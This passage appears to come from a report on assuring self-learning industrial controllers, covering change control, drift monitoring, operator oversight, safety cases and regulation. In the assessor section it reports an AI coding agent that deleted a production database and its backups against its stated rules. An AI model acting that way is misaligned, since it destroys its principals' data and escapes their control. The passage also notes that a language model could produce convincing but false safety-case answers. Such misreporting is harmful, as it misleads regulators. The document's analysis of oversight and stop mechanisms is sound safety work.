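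The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule in paragraph 4 of *Article 43* (European Commission), which requires a new conformity assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system that has already had one. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes are exempt if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* (European Commission) adds that the provider must also have had these changes assessed at that stage. It gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment.

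Article 43(4) determines whether the provider has to repeat the legal procedure, but complying with it doesn't make a change safe. A provider who writes "the model will adapt to local conditions" has specified very little in advance. Specifying a range of settings, a maximum speed of change and a test for each would be much more convincing.

Changing an AI system can also change who is responsible for it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that someone other than the original provider may become the provider if their modification results in a high-risk system. A plant that retrains a supplier's model could therefore take on duties it didn't expect. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the original provider in such cases to share documentation and known failure modes and to give access for testing. The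 requirement doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

The amendments left Article 43(4) unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. They also moved machinery into a group of products to which Article 43 doesn't directly apply, and machinery law has its own test of substantial modification. Article 43(4) is therefore more useful to the column's owners as a model for a change plan than as a rule they can rely on.

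Standards are supposed to supply the detail. The draft European standard prEN 18286 covers the quality management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI, including procedures for managing modifications. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that this draft completed its public enquiry in January 2026, while the related drafts on risk management, robustness and cybersecurity had not yet reached that stage. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish the set in the last quarter of 2026.

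A quality management standard can require a company to record each change, name who approves it and keep the evidence. A company can do all this well and still install a bad controller if its test scenarios leave out hot weather. The owners could use such a standard to organise the signatures in the staged update, but they would still have to work out the tests themselves.

### Whether learning in operation can fit

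A controller that learns in operation changes without passing through any of these steps. It can fit into a controlled change process only if the owners have shown that every setting the learning process can reach is safe, or if the plant can tolerate all of those settings.

The self-tuning gain is an example of the first case. If the learning rule can move the gain only between 1 and 2, the loop is stable at every value in that range unless the delay grows too long. The owners also have to limit how fast the gain changes, because a loop that is stable at each fixed gain can become unstable if the gain moves quickly. They can then approve the range, the speed limit and the longest acceptable delay as a single design, and the gain can change every minute within those limits without a new approval.

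This doesn't work for a neural network, which has too many combinations of parameters to check.

For the second case, suppose a program learns which of two storage tanks to fill first. If both tanks are suitable and each has its own protection against overfilling, the worst outcome is some extra pumping. The owners already found that the column's steam valve failed this test when they classified the controller.

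The IET guide suggests another form of control, in which engineers regularly review how the risks of a changing component have changed, and adjust it. The guide compares this to the short talk workers have just before a job about that day's site conditions. A review at the start of each shift could work for a setting that changes once a day, but it would come too late for one that changes every minute, unless fixed limits already make each change safe.

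Software agents that save new instructions or memories raise the same problem, since each saved item can act as a small, unapproved release. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. They recommend starting with a full list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Plant owners could use that list to identify which actions need limits that the agent can't edit. They could also make the agent's memory read-only while it works, and review proposed additions before they take effect.

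The column's owners can similarly get much of the benefit of continuous learning by letting a copy of the controller learn from live data all year, with no connection to the valve. Twice a year, they can freeze the copy and put it through the staged update like any other new version. The working controller will adapt to a dirty condenser more slowly than one that learns while running the plant, but each version will have passed its tests before it can move the valve.

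## Watching the system in operation and learning from failures

Tests before an update can miss a rare fault, and the plant keeps changing after the tests are done. The column's owners therefore have to notice when the controller is gradually getting worse and, after each failure, work out what happened.

### What to record

If the trip shuts off the steam at 3:12 one morning, an engineer has to reconstruct what the controller did in the hours before. These records would make that possible:

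| Record | What it helps the engineer work out |
|---|---|
| Every sensor reading the controller received | Whether it acted on the true pressure or a wrong one |
| The valve opening it requested, and the actual opening | Whether the fault lay in the controller, a limit or the valve |
| The version of the model, with its limits and settings | Which software to run again |
| Each message received, with the sender's version and the times of sending and arrival | Whether the steam-sharing algorithm sent a bad allowance, or a good one too late |
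| Every override, and the reason for it | Who or what was controlling the steam at each moment |

At one decision a minute, the controller makes 525,600 a year. If the record of each decision takes up a kilobyte, a year's records fill about half a gigabyte, so there is little reason to keep only a sample.

The two algorithms also need a common clock. If the sharing algorithm's clock is two minutes fast, an allowance that caused a pressure rise can appear to have come after the rise.

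Adelard wants operators to be able to query the system about past results and trace those results to the data that produced them. The owners can test their records before they need them by feeding an hour of recorded inputs into the saved version of the controller. If it doesn't reproduce the recorded valve openings, the records are missing something that affected its decisions.

### Warning signs that come often enough to count

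Accidents and trip demands are too rare to reveal a gradual change. Even if drift raises demands on the column's trip from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, there is still a 61 per cent chance of no demand in the first year. The owners need to count something that happens more often and tends to increase before the serious events do.

One candidate is how often the controller reaches its output limit, meaning that it asks for more steam than its cap allows. Suppose this happens 20 times a week on average when all is well. The weekly count varies by chance, and if the events are independent, the probability of exactly n in a week is:

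P(n) = 20ⁿ × e^(−20) / n!

The probabilities for 34 and above add up to 0.0027, so an alarm set at 34 would sound falsely about once every 370 weeks, or seven years. If the true average rises to 30, each week has a 26 per cent chance of reaching 34, and the owners notice after about four weeks on average. If the average rises only to 25, they take about 20 weeks to notice.

The weekly alarm is slow because it ignores every earlier week. A cumulative-sum test carries the excess forward:

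new total = old total + this week's count − 25

The 25 subtracted from each week's count is halfway between the normal average and the average the owners most want to detect. In a normal week the total tends to fall, so it usually stays near zero. It resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 11. If three successive weeks have counts of 28, 27 and 31, the total goes to 3, then 5, then 11, and the alarm sounds even though every count was below 34.

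| True average per week | Weekly alarm at 34 | Cumulative-sum alarm at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (normal) | False alarm about every 7 years | False alarm about every 9 years |
| 25 | Sounds after about 20 weeks | Sounds after about 11 weeks |
| 30 | Sounds after about 4 weeks | Sounds after about 3 weeks |

The cumulative sum is better in every row, and it helps most with small changes, which is what drift usually looks like at first.

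Both tests assume that the events are independent. If they always come in pairs, the weekly test gives a false alarm about every 37 weeks, and operators may start ignoring it. The owners should set the threshold from the variation in their own records and keep the baseline fixed for each approved version. If they reset the baseline every quarter to the recent average, a slow rise can go undetected because the baseline rises with it.

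Some faults do not change the count of limit events. A gap in the training data has no effect until the missing conditions occur, and a valve opening that is slightly too wide is not counted if it stays below the cap. A pressure sensor that reads low may not change the count either. The owners can detect some of these faults by also counting takeovers by the reserve controller and comparing the pressure sensor with a second one. They should also check past records to see whether weeks with many limit events had more takeovers. If they did not, the count may have little to do with safety.

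### What an operator must know and have time to do

Adelard describes three levels of human oversight. With a human in command, the AI acts only when someone asks it to. With a human in the loop, a person approves all decisions or just the main ones. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and steps in when necessary. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic option for nuclear sites but notes that it may not suit rapid decisions. The column's controller makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift, too many for anyone to check properly, so its operator is on the loop.

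A supervisor is useful only if they can recognise that something is wrong and then bring the plant to a safe state. Adelard divides this into several steps: suspecting an error, confirming it, explaining it, stopping it from doing more harm and correcting its cause. Different people may take these steps. On the column, an operator could stop the harm by switching to the reserve controller and leave an engineer to explain the error the next day.

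Human supervision is much better suited to a condenser that gets dirty over months than to a sudden pressure rise. The pressure can rise by 0.2 bar a minute and the trip acts at 8 bar, so at that rate an alarm at 7.6 bar comes two minutes before the trip. The steam delay, the closing valve and a possible sensor error use up the equivalent of a minute and a half, which leaves the operator 30 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and act. An alarm at 7.2 bar would allow two and a half minutes, but would sound more often in normal running.

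Operators also need to understand the AI's limitations and be able, in a sense, to do its task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools, according to Adelard. That ability fades when the AI does the task every day. If the reserve controller takes over 24 times a year and the plant has five shift crews, each crew deals with about five takeovers a year. Regular practice at running the column by hand, on a simulator or in quiet periods, would offset some of the loss of skill.

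Adelard also describes the reverse arrangement, in which the operator decides and the AI raises an alert when it disagrees. This may catch mistakes in monotonous work. But operators who distrust the AI will ignore its alerts, and those who trust it too much may stop checking their own decisions and lose the skill.

The owners can measure how often their operators catch bad advice by showing them, for example, 300 recommendations on a simulator, 30 of them wrong. If the operators reject 24 of the 30, the catch rate is 80 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 61 to 92 per cent. The operators would have to catch all 30 to support the usual HSE assumption that an operator fails once in 10 demands. Even that result would probably overstate how well they do in the real plant, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested, and wrong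 advice may be much rarer there than one in ten.

### The handover on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French civil aviation investigators, ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the readings unreliable. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with different rules.

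According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the report, the aircraft had begun to roll right when the autopilot disconnected. The pilot moved the roll control rapidly, almost from one stop to the other, and raised the nose by up to 11 degrees in 10 seconds, and the aircraft climbed steeply. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators attributed these excessive movements to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude.

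AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure or had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. The aircraft left its safe flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, before the captain returned from his rest. According to AeroSafety World (2012), the crew may have thought the stall warnings were false, or mistaken the shaking for a sign of flying too fast. They took no recovery action, and the aircraft stayed in a stall until it hit the sea.

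One accident can't show how often handovers fail, and this autopilot was static automation that disconnected as designed, but the circumstances would be similar in a plant. Automation tends to disconnect when its inputs become unreliable, so the person who takes over gets the same unreliable inputs, with less time and less recent practice. If the column's two pressure sensors disagree, a monitor that only switches the controller off leaves the operator to work out which sensor is right while the pressure may be rising. It would be better for the reserve controller to reduce the steam to its low, fixed flow first. The display should then show which reading is in doubt, what the controller was last doing and what the operator has to decide.

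### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Macrae used that report and other public documents to study how organisations contribute to such failures.

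The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". Each time it did, it could no longer use her earlier positions to predict her path. The software also didn't allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crossing. With 1.5 seconds left, it treated her as a stationary object.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A function intended to prevent needless hard braking then delayed any response for one second, without alerting the operator in the driver's seat. By then a collision was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the software to rely on the operator in that case rather than brake hard. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Macrae reports would probably have prevented a fatal collision. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only 2.1 feet further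 to get clear.

The operator had 152 hours of experience in the car's autonomous mode. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. According to records, her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

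Macrae gives the organisation more weight. He analysed 48 documents (18 from the NTSB investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports) and grouped the failures into 24 patterns under five sources of risk. The last entry in each row of this table applies that source to the distillation column.

| Source of risk | Example from Tempe | What an investigator could ask at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: how parts depend on each other | A wrong classification prevented a path prediction, which prevented an early response | Which single error could get past several safeguards? |
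| Organisational: roles, supervision and rules | Uber cut the operators in each car from two to one, and didn't routinely check their attention | What changed when the control room last lost a post? |
| Technological: what the equipment can and can't do | The one-second delay reduced needless braking but also delayed necessary braking | Has anyone delayed or silenced an alarm because it sounded too often? |
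| Epistemic: what people know, and what they miss | Operators regularly met people crossing outside crossings, but the design didn't handle this well | What do operators see every week that the hazard analysis leaves out? |
| Cultural: shared values and habits | Managers reportedly concentrated on the number of miles driven | Which figure earns managers praise, and does it measure safety? |

The sources of risk also reinforce one another. Macrae cites reports that the wish to drive more miles contributed to the decision to use one operator per car, which left fewer people to notice the software's mistakes.

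The framework comes from a single accident, and Macrae calls it provisional. Much of the evidence about Uber's culture comes from press interviews with insiders. An investigator with 24 patterns to choose from will probably find several in any company, even one that has never had a serious accident, so finding one doesn't prove that it caused anything. The framework is more useful for deciding what to ask than for proving cause. For example, an investigator who looked only at the operator's phone use would recommend stricter discipline. But the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of relying on automation, so the next operator would probably have been distracted too.

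### Reporting incidents and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The column has 24 takeovers a year and one trip demand every ten years, or 240 takeovers for each demand. Each takeover is a chance to find a fault before it causes harm.

Somebody has to study them, though. Macrae cites a report that serious near misses at Uber, including a car that drove on the pavement, went unreviewed for several days. He concludes that companies should limit their operations to what they can learn from. If the column's controller reaches its limit 20 times a week and each review takes an engineer half an hour, the reviews take 10 hours a week. An engineer with only five hours falls behind by 10 reviews each week. The owners could review every takeover and a random sample of these routine events. If takeovers also go unreviewed, the owners should reduce the controller's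 authority until they catch up.

Aviation has several practices that a plant could adopt. Flight recorders preserve the details of an accident, and airlines routinely check flight data for smaller departures from safety limits. Staff can report mistakes and near misses without punishment. Investigators look for causes separately from any legal process that assigns blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, doesn't determine fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Macrae argues that investigations of autonomous systems need similar protection, because people who fear punishment share less information.

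The owners can start by not tying anyone's bonus to a low number of reports. A rise in reports may just mean that people are more willing to speak up, so the owners should judge the controller by automatic counts of events such as takeovers. Operators can report what those counts miss, for instance that the valve "hunts" on cold mornings or that everyone on the night shift ignores a certain alarm.

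Aviation's practice transfers only partly. Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, so a fault found in one can lead to an inspection of all the others. Two refineries that buy the same learned controller may train it on different records and end up with different faults. They can still share the cause of a fault, such as "the training data contained no warm water with high feed", because another plant can check its own records for the same gap. Commercial concerns may make companies hesitate to share even this. Macrae found signs of secrecy even within Uber, where staff reportedly had limited access to safety data.

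### When the version that failed no longer exists

Uber changed its software extensively after the crash. Fortune (2019) reports that the company told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. As with any repair of a known failure, this provides little evidence about other hazards, and it doesn't explain why the old version failed.

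To learn why a failure happened, investigators need the version of the algorithm that was running at the time, because a newer one might respond quite differently. Suppose the column's controller opened the steam valve to 60 per cent just before the trip acted. An engineer can feed the recorded inputs into the same version, confirm that its output is again 60 per cent, and then change one input at a time. If lowering the cooling-water temperature from 26°C to 22°C reduces the opening to 45 per cent, and changing the other inputs makes little difference, the likely fault is the controller's response to warm cooling water.

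If a system is retrained offline, its owners only have to keep every version they release. A controller that learns in operation may overwrite the faulty version within a minute. Saving a network with 10 million parameters every minute, at four bytes per parameter, would take about 21 terabytes a year. The owners could instead save a full copy once a day, along with every training record and random number used since, and rerun the learning up to the moment of the failure. This works only if the rerun reproduces the parameters exactly, so they should test it before an accident happens. For a software agent, they would also need its instructions, memory and saved tools as they were at the time of the failure.

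Whichever kind of system they have, owners should set it up so that a trip, a takeover or an operator's override automatically stops any learning and copies the controller, the sharing algorithm and the last day's records to storage that neither algorithm can alter. Operators can then return quickly to an earlier version without losing the evidence.

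## Writing the safety case and judging it

The column's owners now have test results, hazard analyses, signed update records and operating logs. They need a safety case to connect each record to a claim, because the records alone don't explain why anyone should believe the column is safe. In ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide for British nuclear inspectors, the duty-holder owns the case and is its main user, while the regulator only reviews it.

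Safety cases spread in Britain after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, in which a fire on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. Stroud (2026) recounts in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* that offshore operators then had to show they had identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks to ALARP.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the trip fails on no more than 0.005 of demands". Evidence is something people can check, such as a test record, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim.

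Stroud uses a car's annual test certificate as an example. A certificate from April is good evidence that the car was roadworthy in April. To claim that it is roadworthy in October, the driver also has to argue that nothing important has worn out since. The car in Stroud's example passed with a nail in one tyre, so even in April there was something to monitor. An engineer who uses only tests of last year's controller to support a claim about this year's leaves out the same argument.

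Stroud lists five kinds of step that an argument can use:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "Safe enough" becomes "overpressure no more than 0.001 times a year".
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as demands on the trip that the controller causes and demands from everything else.
- Substitution replaces one thing with an equivalent, as when a simulated column stands in for the real one.
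- Calculation or proof derives a claim from others.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a record directly to the claim it supports.

The column's case is weakest at substitution, because so much of its evidence comes from a simulator.

An argument is valid if true premises would make its conclusion true, and sound if the premises are also true. A calculation with the wrong demand rate can therefore be valid and still give a false answer.

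### A safety case for the column

This illustrative case covers only overpressure. A real one would also cover leaks, fires and maintenance.

The top claim is that overpressure happens no more than 0.001 times a year, and that the owners have reduced the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It applies to this site with version 3 of the controller and version 5 of the steam-sharing algorithm, and with the reserve controller running the column whenever cooling water is above 24°C.

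| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trip: it fails on no more than 0.005 of demands, and neither algorithm can alter it | It has its own sensor, logic and valve, and receives no messages | 600 correct responses in a row on a test rig, yearly test records, wiring drawings, inspections for plugged connections |
| Envelope: the learned controller starts no more than 0.2 dangerous pressure rises a year, and the reserve controller stops nine in ten | The reserve controller takes over at 7.6 bar, early enough for the fastest expected rise | 750 fresh simulated upsets without a failure while the reserve controller was disconnected, valve timing tests, takeover logs |
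| Communication links: no wrong, late or missing message raises these rates | The receiver rejects bad messages, and swings between the two versions die out | STPA results, joint tests of versions 3 and 5, a test with the whole network down |
| Updates: the versions running are the versions tested | Only a staged update can change them | Matching file fingerprints (short codes that change if a file does), signatures, a practised return to the old version |
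| ALARP: no further improvement is reasonably practicable | The learned controller brings a real benefit, and better protection would cost grossly more than it is worth | Comparison with a well-tuned conventional controller, a costed list of rejected improvements |

The owners combine the figures like this, counting the original 0.1 demands a year as coming from everything other than the learned controller:

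demands on the trip = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.12 a year

overpressure = 0.12 × 0.005 = 0.0006 a year

This meets the target with some room for error. If the learned controller starts one dangerous rise a year, five times the claimed rate, overpressure happens 0.001 times a year, exactly the limit. But if the reserve controller also stops only half of those rises, the frequency is 0.003 a year, three times the limit.

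ONR expects a safety case to identify its own optimism, uncertainty and weaknesses. The owners should therefore state that the 750 upsets came from a simulator, that they have no records from hot weather, and that confirming the demand rate directly would take many years of operation.

### Which claim each change invalidates

| Change | Claims that lose their evidence |
|---|---|
| Engineers install a retrained controller | Envelope and communication links |
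| Engineers install a new version of the sharing algorithm | Communication links, and the envelope if the simulated upsets used the old version |
| The steam valve slows down | Envelope |
| The owners raise production | Envelope, and the trip if the pressure can now rise faster than its valve can close |
| Technicians move the trip's sensor to a shared connection, or miss its yearly test | Trip |
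| Another unit joins the steam main | Communication links |
| Somebody switches on learning in operation | Updates at once, then the envelope and communication links when the first parameter changes |
| A conventional controller becomes just as good | ALARP |

The top claim depends on all five, so it loses its support in every row. The trip claim still holds after most of the changes, so the column remains protected while the owners repair the rest of the case. But they no longer know how often the trip has to act.

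Zheng and colleagues suggest making the communication claim easier to check by writing a contract for each connection. The contract lists what a component assumes about its inputs and what its outputs should satisfy. For the sharing algorithm, it might list the assumption that requests stay within the owners' size limit and the requirement that the allowance stay within their rate limit. A component that can't meet its contract should report "unknown" rather than pass on a guess. Engineers keep a version history of each contract and revise it when the model, its data or its operating conditions change. A contract for a learned model records what engineers intend, so they still need tests or limits to show that the model complies.

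### The York method for learned components

In 2021, the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. It has six stages, and each one produces evidence and a piece of the argument, based on a template. On the column, they might look like this:

1. Scoping. Engineers use the hazard analysis of the whole system to decide what the learned component must do for safety. The column's controller must start no more than 0.2 dangerous pressure rises a year.
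2. Safety requirements. They turn this into things they can measure in the model, including how well it copes with variation. For example, it must cut the steam within a minute when the pressure passes 7.4 bar, even if a reading is wrong by 0.1 bar.
3. Data management. They specify what the data must contain and check whether it does. The missing days with both warm water and high feed should come to light here. They also set aside data for verification that the developers don't see.
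4. Model learning. Developers train the model, test it themselves, and record why they chose that type of model and those settings.
5. Model verification. Other people check the trained model against the stage 2 requirements, by testing it on the reserved data or by formal proof.
6. Model deployment. Engineers connect the model to the rest of the system, test the two together, and plan how to detect and handle wrong outputs in use.

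Engineers can go back to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a problem. AMLAS was written mainly for models trained offline on examples with known answers, and it assumes that the model verified in stage 5 is the one deployed in stage 6. Offline retraining fits this assumption because engineers repeat the stages from data management onwards for each release. When a model learns in operation, new data change its parameters during stage 6, and nobody repeats stage 5 before the changed model moves the valve.

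AMLAS also focuses on one component. The sharing algorithm would appear only as part of the controller's environment, so the owners would have to build a separate argument about the two together. AMLAS doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so two teams could follow all six stages and finish with very different confidence in their models.

### Letting operating data change the case

A safety case can go out of date without anyone noticing. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic" safety cases, in which engineers link claims to measurements from the running system. New data can then strengthen a claim or lead the owners to withdraw it. Smith (2022) argues in *Inside the Pyramid* that cases which evolve this way might address "shelf-ware", cases that nobody opens after approval.

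Suppose the column's owners claim that the reserve controller takes over twice a month on average, and the only alternative they consider is four times a month. A month with n takeovers is e²/2ⁿ times as likely under the first rate as under the second, so each month they update the odds that the claim is true:

new odds = old odds × 7.4 / 2ⁿ

If they start 90 per cent confident, the odds are 9 to 1. A month with one takeover raises their confidence to 97 per cent, and a month with six lowers it to 51 per cent. Three consecutive months with four takeovers each would lower it from 90 to 47 per cent. If the rule is to withdraw the claim below 50 per cent, the learned controller would then lose its authority until somebody found the cause.

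Operating data can't confirm the top claim in this way, because overpressure is too rare. A sensible rule would let the program reduce the controller's authority automatically but require a person's approval to increase it. Like other operating records, the monthly counts can be added together only if they cover the same version.

Eide and Holt describe a broader version, in which approval covers a region of acceptable states, B, and the owners track how far the current state S is from it:

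distance = 0 if S is inside B, otherwise the gap to the nearest point of B

They admit that no single number can measure this for a real system, so the owners would monitor several indirect indicators. They propose cutting the system's authority if its behaviour leaves the region, but seeking a new approval instead if its surroundings gradually leave it. That would be a mistake on the column, because the learned controller would keep control of the steam valve in unfamiliar hot weather while people arranged the approval. The reserve controller should take over first.

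There is little evidence on dynamic safety cases from real systems. In 2020, Erfan Asaadi, Denney and colleagues showed that one ingredient, a running estimate of confidence, can be calculated for a realistic aircraft system that steers along a runway using a camera and a neural network. They didn't test whether a dynamic case prevents accidents, and no operator of a hazardous plant appears to have published results from relying on one.

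### Recording the doubts

Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires people to write their doubts into the case. A doubt that could overturn a claim or a step in the argument is called a defeater. The team gives each defeater its own evidence and argument, and either refutes it or changes the case. Stroud describes the goal as "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt or new evidence would change the decision.

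A reviewer might write, "The developers may have seen the 750 test upsets." The safety engineer can refute this with access records showing that nobody opened the files before the test. Another reviewer might write, "The simulator leaves out dirt in the condenser." In this example that is true, so the team has to improve the simulator, narrow the claim to a clean condenser, or find evidence that the dirt doesn't matter.

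Assurance 2.0 also involves judging how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. A controller that fails in 0.1 per cent of upsets has a 47 per cent chance of passing all 750 simulated tests, and one that fails in 0.5 per cent has a 2.3 per cent chance. The better controller is about 20 times as likely to pass, so a pass is useful evidence of the lower failure rate. But if a controller is dangerous only when the condenser is dirty, and the simulator does not model dirt, it is just as likely to pass as a safe one, so the 750 results provide no evidence about that danger.

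A team can record only the doubts it thinks of, and a long list of trivial defeaters can hide a serious one. Indefeasible confidence in the learned controller is probably unattainable, though it may be a reasonable aim for claims about the trip.

### An assessor's questions

An assessor should ask about the scope and versions first, because test results mean little until those are clear. Regulators have practised on mock cases, but the column's owners can ask themselves these questions before an inspector arrives.

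| Question | Satisfactory answer | Unsatisfactory answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What are you claiming, and where does it apply? | "Overpressure no more than 0.001 times a year, on this column, with these two versions." | "The AI is safe." |
| 2. What may change without approval? | "Nothing in either model. Their files are read-only, and we check the fingerprints every day." | "Only minor adjustments, according to the supplier." |
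| 3. Which evidence belongs to the running version? | "These tests. Each record carries the fingerprint of the installed file." | "Every version so far has tested well." |
| 4. Who checked it apart from the developers? | "Our safety engineer, using upsets the developers had never seen." | "The developers ran their tests twice." |
| 5. What happens when a communicating partner is updated? | "The new pair can't start until we have tested it together." | "Nothing, because the message format is the same." |
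| 6. What if the algorithm does the worst thing it can? | "It opens the valve fully. The reserve controller acts at 7.6 bar and the trip at 8." | "It has never done that." |
| 7. Who can stop the system, and how? | "Anyone on shift, with a switch that bypasses the controller. Each crew has practised." | "The controller hands over when it isn't confident." |
| 8. What would make you withdraw the case? | "Any demand on the trip, or 12 takeovers in three months." | "An accident." |
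| 9. What are you least sure about? | "Hot weather. The reserve controller runs the column until we have data." | "There are no significant weaknesses." |

The fourth question reflects a practice in the nuclear industry. Stroud describes a justification with two "legs", one showing that the manufacturer worked well and the other consisting of independent checks. A technique can count toward only one leg. Learned models weaken the first leg because there is little agreement on good development practice, and the second because outsiders may be able to test the model only as a black box.

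For the seventh, Stroud cites a company founder's April 2026 account of an AI coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups with a single command. When asked to explain, the agent accurately listed the safety rules it had broken. An algorithm may exceed a limit that it can state correctly, so the assessor should look for a stop mechanism that works even when the algorithm breaks its rules.

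The assessor should also ask who wrote the case and whether they used AI. ONR expects duty-holders to disclose where they used AI to draft the text, build the arguments or carry out safety analysis, and to check the results. A language model could easily produce all nine satisfactory answers for a plant that has done none of the work, so the assessor needs to see the switch, the fingerprints and the test records.

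### Nimrod and the case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official review and concluded in 2009 that leaked fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air pipe, and that this danger had been part of the design for decades.

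BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that it should have exposed the danger but was full of errors. The company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified" while presenting the work as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, hadn't checked it properly, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it. He thought the underlying fault was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork to confirm that assumption.

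Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that this risk is built into the method, because people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants them to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead. On the column, for example, an engineer who has to renew the case by Friday after two quiet years will probably treat those years as proof of safety and copy the rest of the case from the last version.

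Defenders reply that Nimrod shows what happens when people write a safety case badly. Haddon-Cave didn't recommend abolishing safety cases. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" and make them short, proportionate and easy to understand, with the people who operate the equipment closely involved. Defenders also point out that a written argument gives critics something specific to attack, and that using defeaters addresses Leveson's objection by making the search for faults part of writing the case.

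Both sides have a point, but there is little good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents, partly because industries that adopt them usually change other things at the same time. The Nimrod review is strong evidence that a safety case can fail completely even with an independent adviser, but it can't show how often this happens or whether a checklist would have done better. Defeaters should help, but a team that already believes the aircraft is safe can fill in a list of doubts as carelessly as any other form. Paying a reviewer to find faults and giving them the power to stop the column would probably help more.

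### Simpler cases

In 2025, a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton criticised British nuclear safety cases as too long and complicated. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) recommended shorter cases without duplication, written to help the duty-holder run the plant. Fingleton describes one excessive review in which inspectors questioned a reactor design partly because it differed from practice at the Sizewell B power station. One alternative they raised would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. They accepted the original design after much delay and expense.

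The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promises concise cases that duty-holders own and understand, "not developed by consultancies to tick boxes for regulators". ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced the current inspectors' guide, which replaced two older ones in June. Site operators have also promised simpler cases, and ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the date for new methods to be fully in place. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, cautions that cases will still need enough technical detail to satisfy ONR.

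The taskforce wanted to build reactors faster and more cheaply, which was not Haddon-Cave's aim, but both wanted safety cases that people use. The column's owners could put the top claim, the five supporting claims and the table of changes on two pages, with links to the evidence. They can cut repeated descriptions of the plant, but they should keep the assumptions, version numbers and known weaknesses, because a shift supervisor may need to find out on a hot afternoon that no evidence supports using the learned controller above 24°C.

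## How regulators that set goals can oversee these systems

A regulator reviewing the owners' safety case for the column could require a particular kind of controller and particular tests, or it could state how safe the column has to be and make the owners show that it is. The choice matters more when algorithms change, because a rule that suits one version may make no sense for the next.

### Rules and goals

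A prescriptive law specifies what a company must do, for example "test every pressure trip once a year". A goal-setting law states what the company must achieve, such as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and lets the company choose how. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, describes UK law on safety, security and environmental protection as largely goal-setting in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026).

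Rules have advantages. An inspector can check a test date in a minute, and a small company without a safety department knows what to do. Rules work best for equipment that engineers understand well and that changes slowly, such as a pressure trip.

A single testing rule would not suit every learned controller, and it could be out of date before it applied. Suppose a rulebook required 500 simulated upsets before each release. The column needed 750 to support its demand rate, so its owners could follow the rule and still not know whether they had met their target. A program that only chooses which of two safe tanks to fill first might need none. If a rule takes three years to agree and engineers release two versions a year, they will have released six versions before it applies.

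A rule that engineers must test every change before use would in effect ban controllers that adjust themselves every minute. Such a ban may be right, but it would be better to adopt it deliberately.

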